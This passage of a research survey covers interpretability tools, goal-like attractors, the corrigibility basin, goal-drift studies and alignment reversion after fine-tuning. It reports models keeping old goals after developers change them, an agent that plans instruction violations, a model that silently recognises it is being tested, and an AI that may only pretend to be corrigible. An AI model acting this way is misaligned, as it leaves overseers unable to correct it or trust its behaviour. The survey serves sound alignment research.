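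It is less clear how much of this success depends on singular learning theory. Here φ was the loss on a set of test questions, which describes the network's behavior rather than one of its parts. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain that when φ is the loss on a single example, the susceptibilities are a form of influence function, an established tool for estimating how training examples affect a model's predictions. If the random walk makes only tiny moves, equally in all directions, the covariance is roughly proportional to the overlap between the gradients of the two losses, and researchers can calculate that overlap without sampling. Retraining on data weighted according to those gradients would show whether averaging over nearby settings of the network's weights makes a difference.

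### Practical worth

Unlike clustering susceptibilities, which doesn't require a known structure, patterning always needs a target. In the small models, the target was a known circuit or a pair of known solutions. In the reward model, it was a benchmark that varies the style of answers but not their substance. *Patterning* suggests that developers might one day require that no part of a model respond to deception in its data, but they would first need data that isolate deception. Wang and colleagues expect flattery and reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways) to be harder to specify than length, because they are more entangled with real quality.

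The method also requires a lot of computation. Finding the weights for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows with the square of a model's size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed set of tokens grows only in proportion to size. But larger models also train on more text, so measuring every training token would cancel this advantage. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict most of the susceptibilities.

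For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, the measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each target required another full training run. The training-data weights can be reused within a model family. They raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

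Patterning has changed how a large model scores answers, including answers to safety questions. On the safety questions, the clearest effect was an unwanted one on harmless requests. Wang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the new reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would behave more safely. *Patterning* describes its applications to alignment as prospective.

The largest laboratories have meanwhile moved toward tools with more immediate uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which gives priority to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months,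 especially detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Lindsey explains that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Reading their outputs and written reasoning would then catch fewer problems, so monitors that inspect a model's internal activity are more urgent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's activations into text. One copy of the model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognized it was being tested without saying so.

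Susceptibilities are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring because they describe how a model would respond to different training data, rather than what it is computing in a particular conversation. They are better suited to finding causes, as when researchers traced the reward model's side effect to 2,112 training pairs. This requires the training data, which usually only the developer has. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool could identify the problem without the training data.

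## Whether goals can be understood as attractors

Calling a model misaligned suggests that it pursues the wrong goals, but nobody knows how to read a goal directly from a network's weights. On the dynamical view, we can instead look for an outcome that a system and its environment reach from many starting points and return to after a disturbance. Such an outcome is a goal-like attractor, but not necessarily a goal, because a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also fits this description.

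### Flint's optimizing systems

The definition follows *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020), which describes an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set to a much smaller target set, even if someone disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything that takes part, such as a building site together with its workers. If someone takes down a wall at night, the workers rebuild it, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. A billiard table doesn't qualify, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they stop. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that gets out.

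Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, it will still reach the right answer, but only for some new values. If the new value is −1, the program ends at −1.414, and if it is 30, the estimates grow without bound. A claim that a system returns to an outcome therefore has to specify which disturbances the system can recover from.

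Flint points out that an optimizing system is nearly the same thing as a dynamical system with attractors. *Defining optimization* lists this as a difficulty for most definitions of optimization, since they count anything that settles into an attractor as optimizing. Flint accepts that trees, which can grow back after someone cuts through the trunk, are optimizing systems, even though no part of a tree directs its growth.

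### What a ball in a bowl lacks

Four systems show how little the definition requires:

| System | Returns after a small disturbance | Gets around an obstacle | Acts differently if its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Often, against weaker players | Yes | Yes, if it has the new rules |
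| Model that always drifts to one topic | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. But if an electrician connects it to the air conditioner instead of the heater, it will make a cold room colder, because it responds to the temperature and not to the effect of its own switching. A chess program can reach checkmate in many ways, and when the opponent blocks one attack, it searches for another. If a new rule made stalemate a win, a program that searched ahead under that rule would start to play for stalemate.

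A system therefore needs two properties before "goal" is a fair description. It should have flexible means, so that it finds another route when the usual one fails. It should also be sensitive to consequences, so that it stops doing something that no longer leads to the outcome. Flint illustrates the first property by adding a robot to the ball's valley. A barrier stops a ball rolling on its own, but a capable robot lifts the ball over it.

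Flint also considers whether a tiny change can give a system a different target. If it can, that is useful evidence that something inside the system represents the target, but it isn't sufficient, since turning a thermostat's dial also changes its target.

The spiritual conversations between copies of Claude ended in similar places, but that doesn't show that the model had a goal of reaching them. To check, testers could tell the model that the conversation will end if it raises consciousness in the first ten turns. A model with the goal of discussing consciousness would wait until turn 11, while a model with only a habit would probably bring it up earlier. This test doesn't require looking inside the model.

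### The corner and the cheese

An outcome can attract a system running with fixed weights, or a type of behavior can attract the weights during training. An experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) shows that these properties are separate.

They trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a 13 × 13 grid. The outer squares were walls, and the inner 11 × 11 squares were open. Finding the cheese earned a reward that shrank by 2 percent with each extra step. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of training episodes and at a random position in the rest. The network had no memory. At each step it received the whole grid and produced a probability for each of the four moves.

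The researchers measured regret, which is the gap between the average reward of a policy (the network's rule for choosing moves) and the best possible average. Regret fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. They repeated the training with 25 random seeds and estimated the LLC in each phase, with regret in place of loss:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
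|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose quickly at each transition as regret fell. All three phases appeared in 23 of the 25 runs, although the researchers had chosen the settings most likely to produce them.

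A mouse that heads for the corner finds the cheese in 57.5 percent of training episodes. It succeeds whenever the cheese is in the corner, and also when the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right, as in 29 percent of random placements. Stopping training in this phase would produce goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves competently in new situations but pursues an outcome its developers did not intend. When the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse keeps heading for the corner even after someone moves the cheese.

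While the network runs, the corner is an attractor in phases 1 and 2. If someone moves the mouse, it returns to the corner unless it happens to find the cheese first. In phase 1 the network ignores the picture, so the mouse is much like a ball rolling down a slope. In phase 3, moving the cheese changes where the mouse goes, but this doesn't show that the mouse can vary how it reaches the cheese, because the grid has no obstacles to get around.

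During training, though, the corner policy is temporary. If the cheese is sometimes placed elsewhere, more training eventually moves the weights to a policy that seeks the cheese. With a reward that shrinks by only 1 percent per step and at least 60 percent random placements, the agents skipped phase 2. An outcome can therefore be a stable attractor for the mouse even if the policy that leads to it is unstable under training.

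### What the LLC adds to watching the mouse

The grid allows only 14,520 combinations of positions, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the policy for every one. They identified the phases from this complete input-output description, without needing the LLC. A simple formula that uses the training settings and not the LLC also predicted when phase 2 would begin, with an error of at most about 9 percent.

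In every run, the LLC gradually fell later in phase 3, although the policy hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as SGD moving toward simpler representations of the same policy. Such a change could affect how the network responds to further training, but they did not test that.

They also estimated the LLC using only grids with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 are equally good. Even so, the estimate often spiked or changed direction at the transition between the two phases. A developer who tested only those grids would have seen no difference in the mouse's behavior but might have noticed one in the LLC. But the estimates were very noisy and couldn't have shown the developer what had changed. One test with the cheese in the opposite corner would have been more informative.

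### Why a simpler policy can win

Elliott and colleagues extend the free energy formula to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and use it to argue that learning can favor a misaligned policy. The condition is the same as for supervised learning, with regret in place of loss and n as the number of episodes. Learning favors the simpler policy as long as its LLC is lower by more than n / log n times its extra regret.

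A suboptimal policy may therefore be a different kind of solution, rather than an unfinished version of the optimal one. This matters because theoretical guarantees of alignment usually assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy.

The average gap in LLC between phases 2 and 3 is about 203. After a million episodes, n / log n is about 72,000, so the simpler policy remains favored only if its regret is higher by less than 0.003. If the LLCs stayed the same, the corner policy would meet this condition only when fewer than about 1 in 220 episodes placed the cheese at random. The argument is therefore strongest for misaligned policies that almost never lose reward in training. Tests resembling the training data would also be most likely to miss these policies.

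It also assumes that the misaligned policy is the simpler one, which is true in this maze but need not be true elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues suggest that seeking resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for every environment, so learning could favor it even if it earned somewhat less reward. They do not test this experimentally.

As in supervised learning, the result applies to a Bayesian posterior, and Elliott and colleagues call its precise relationship to SGD an open problem. Their results suggest that the two can differ widely. With the main settings, the regret of phase 2 is about 0.37 higher than in phase 3, so the formula predicts a switch at about 4,600 episodes. In the run they show in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, each based on a batch of episodes. Unless those batches contained only two or three episodes, SGD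 took longer to switch than the formula implies. The theory correctly predicted the order of the phases, which is all the researchers had claimed.

The theorem also requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds in the maze, where the result of every move is certain, but not in environments where an agent can exceed that reward by luck.

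### The corrigibility basin

The best-known claim about attractors in AI alignment concerns corrigibility, the property of an AI that helps people to correct it, shut it down and stay informed about what it does. Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that it has a broad basin of attraction. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences will be corrigible if the overseer wants it to be.
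2. These preferences are easy to predict. Even a rough model of people is enough to know that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to lie to them.
3. An agent that knows the overseer's preferences only approximately still knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. It will therefore help to correct its own errors, and it will prefer to build successors that share the overseer's preferences rather than its own flawed version.
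4. Errors then shrink over time, unless one is large enough to destroy corrigibility itself.

By contrast, an agent that pursues a flawed set of preferences would pass the flaws on. Suppose each generation of AI adds a random error with a typical size of 1. If agents pass on old errors in full, the typical total after 100 generations is 10. If each generation halves the errors it inherits, the typical total levels off at about 1.15. Developers would then only have to get close enough to the target, which is why Christiano is relatively optimistic about alignment.

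The correction has to work for every kind of error, though. If one kind grew by 10 percent per generation, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1 after 49 generations, even if all the others shrank. Christiano concedes that some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin, and hopes that developers can design agents in which such changes are unlikely. One reply is that a single motive, the wish to do what the overseer wants, would correct many kinds of error at once. But then damage to that motive would disable all of those corrections.

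*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, 2025) argues that the basin metaphor abstractly describes how engineers find problems in an AI, work out the causes and design fixes. Corrigibility is necessary because an agent without it would have reasons to interfere with this process. If Gillen is right, much of the pull toward good outcomes comes from the engineers and is limited by their ability to notice problems.

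An opposite tendency also works against the third step. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them, so an agent outside the basin might protect the errors in its goals. The paper proposes a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that allows updates.

*The limits of corrigibility* challenges the second step. Predicting that someone wants an off button to work is easy, but an AI that makes powerful, long-term decisions would need to work out human values before it could tell what counts as serving its overseer. Christiano also reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent than they are. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather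 than be a principle it looks up and reinterprets.

None of these arguments comes with an experiment. Researchers could give several agents slightly different errors about an overseer's preferences, have each agent help train a successor, and measure whether the errors shrink. Observing behavior might not be enough, because an agent that only pretended to be corrigible would also accept corrections while people were watching. A reliable way to read a model's internals would help more here than in any other case in this section.

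### Whether agents return to their goals

Goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, is easier to study. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, and news articles and emails then pushed it toward the other goal. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The study measured only behavior and made no claims about internal states.

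*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test whether newer models return to a goal after being moved away from it. Under pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently went back to maximizing profits, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further.

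The last two models stayed on course from one starting point and drifted off course from another, which looks like two basins of attraction. But the old transcript and the pressure remained in the context at every later step, so the disturbance never ended, as in Kaplanski's text loops with a full history. Deleting the transcript but keeping the drifted portfolio would show whether the models recover once the disturbance ends.

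GPT-5.1's recovery has a similarly simple explanation, since the system prompt also stayed in the context and the model could reread its goal at every step. The experiment shows that the model, prompt and simulation together return to the goal, but not that the network has a goal of its own.

Whether an agent seems to have recovered depends on the measure. In another test, agents had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profits. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, many put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell their existing holdings. Their new purchases alone would suggest that they had returned to their goal, but their portfolios showed that they hadn't.

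Resistance to drift isn't always good. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new one. An agent that keeps its goal when a stranger objects is reliable, but it is not corrigible if it also keeps that goal after its developers change the instructions.

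Agents can also be easier to push in one direction than in the other. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to favor one value over another, and planted comments in the code supporting the other value. When the instruction favored speed and the comments supported security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to violating the instruction in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. When the values were swapped, it rarely drifted. This resembles the asymmetry that Kelly proposed to measure, but the comments accumulated over the tasks, so the results don't show that the agent would keep violating the instruction without them.

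Behavior alone didn't always show whether a missing security check was a mistake or a decision, so the researchers also had another model read the agents' messages. This confirmed that GPT-5 mini had planned its violations in the speed experiment. Some violations that occurred without any pressure looked more like failures to follow the instruction.

### A restoring force or ordinary noise

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations levels off instead of growing without limit. They measured how far a model's token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn, and fitted

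change at the next turn = a + b × current distance

A negative b means that large distances tend to shrink, which the researchers interpret as a restoring force. The equilibrium is the distance at which the expected change is zero, −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20.4, and 17.6 when they reminded the model of its goal.

But random variation alone also makes b negative. The apparent pull in Ko and Geiping's debates has the same problem. If each turn's distance were an independent random number around a fixed average, the slope would be −1, and the correlation between the current distance and the next change would be −0.71. A steady distance from GPT-4.1 may also reflect a difference in how the two models write rather than drift.

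The reminders are better evidence because they disturb the process. For most models, they immediately reduced the distance from the goal, but in some cases it then rose back to its earlier level. That looks like a return to an equilibrium, although an unwelcome one because it is away from the goal. The conversations were too short to establish how general this is.

### Long runs in 2026

More recent agents seem to keep their goals well while changing their plans. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls per game. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of a run, while all of its work still served the goal. Most of the departures reflected changes approved after the agent wrote the plan. This is some evidence that an agent can change how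 it pursues a goal without drifting from it, which would be missed by measuring only adherence to the plan.

Other long runs end in a less useful attractor. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes a benchmark in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The loops were not clearly connected to the context window filling up, so a lack of memory probably doesn't fully explain them.

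*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed way to separate drift from sensible adaptation. A single score can also conflate different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes agents whose context no longer contains the goal from agents that lose track of what the goal refers to even though it is still in their context. Restoring the missing text is the remedy for the first failure but would do little for the second. An evaluator can often tell the two apart by checking the context, without examining the network's activations.

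### Reversion after fine-tuning

Training might have attractors of its own. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment training stretches a model like a spring, and that further fine-tuning lets it return toward the behavior it learned in pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Under their theorem, a disturbance changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pre-training data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes a thousand times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. However, the theorem assumes the model learns all the data together, while developers train on the datasets one after another.

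In the main experiment, the researchers trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline was fast at first and then slowed. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews had the same result, and the effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training.

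This is not a very direct test of attraction, because the unsafe examples themselves pushed the models in the direction they moved. Reversion after a neutral disturbance would be more convincing. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work that is closer to such a test, in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples with the largest gradients, which are those the aligned model fits worst, contribute most to reversion.

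They also compared how hard it was to train a model on an earlier checkpoint's answers and on a later one's. For every model and dataset they tried, the loss was lower going backward, to the earlier checkpoint's answers. But loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier checkpoint may just have written more predictable text.

The models that started out safer had lower safety scores than the others after the second round of fine-tuning. If a model's score were its whole state, and training changed it smoothly, the safer models could have approached the others but never fallen below them. The score must therefore leave out something that affects how a model responds to training. Testing the models before the second round would have given the wrong ranking of their safety afterward, but running the same fine-tuning on a copy would have revealed the problem without access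 to the internals.

The experiments on emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) give little evidence of a strong attractor toward either good or bad behavior. Models that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning recovered almost immediately when given a few aligned examples, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. With the lengths equalized, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles, and their behavior followed the most recent data. This is consistent with the work of Zhang and colleagues, who varied the learning rate schedule but did not find a better-aligned solution.

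Examining the models' internals has not yet settled the question. *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature, so the best way to learn whether a repaired model would relapse is still to fine-tune a copy and test it.
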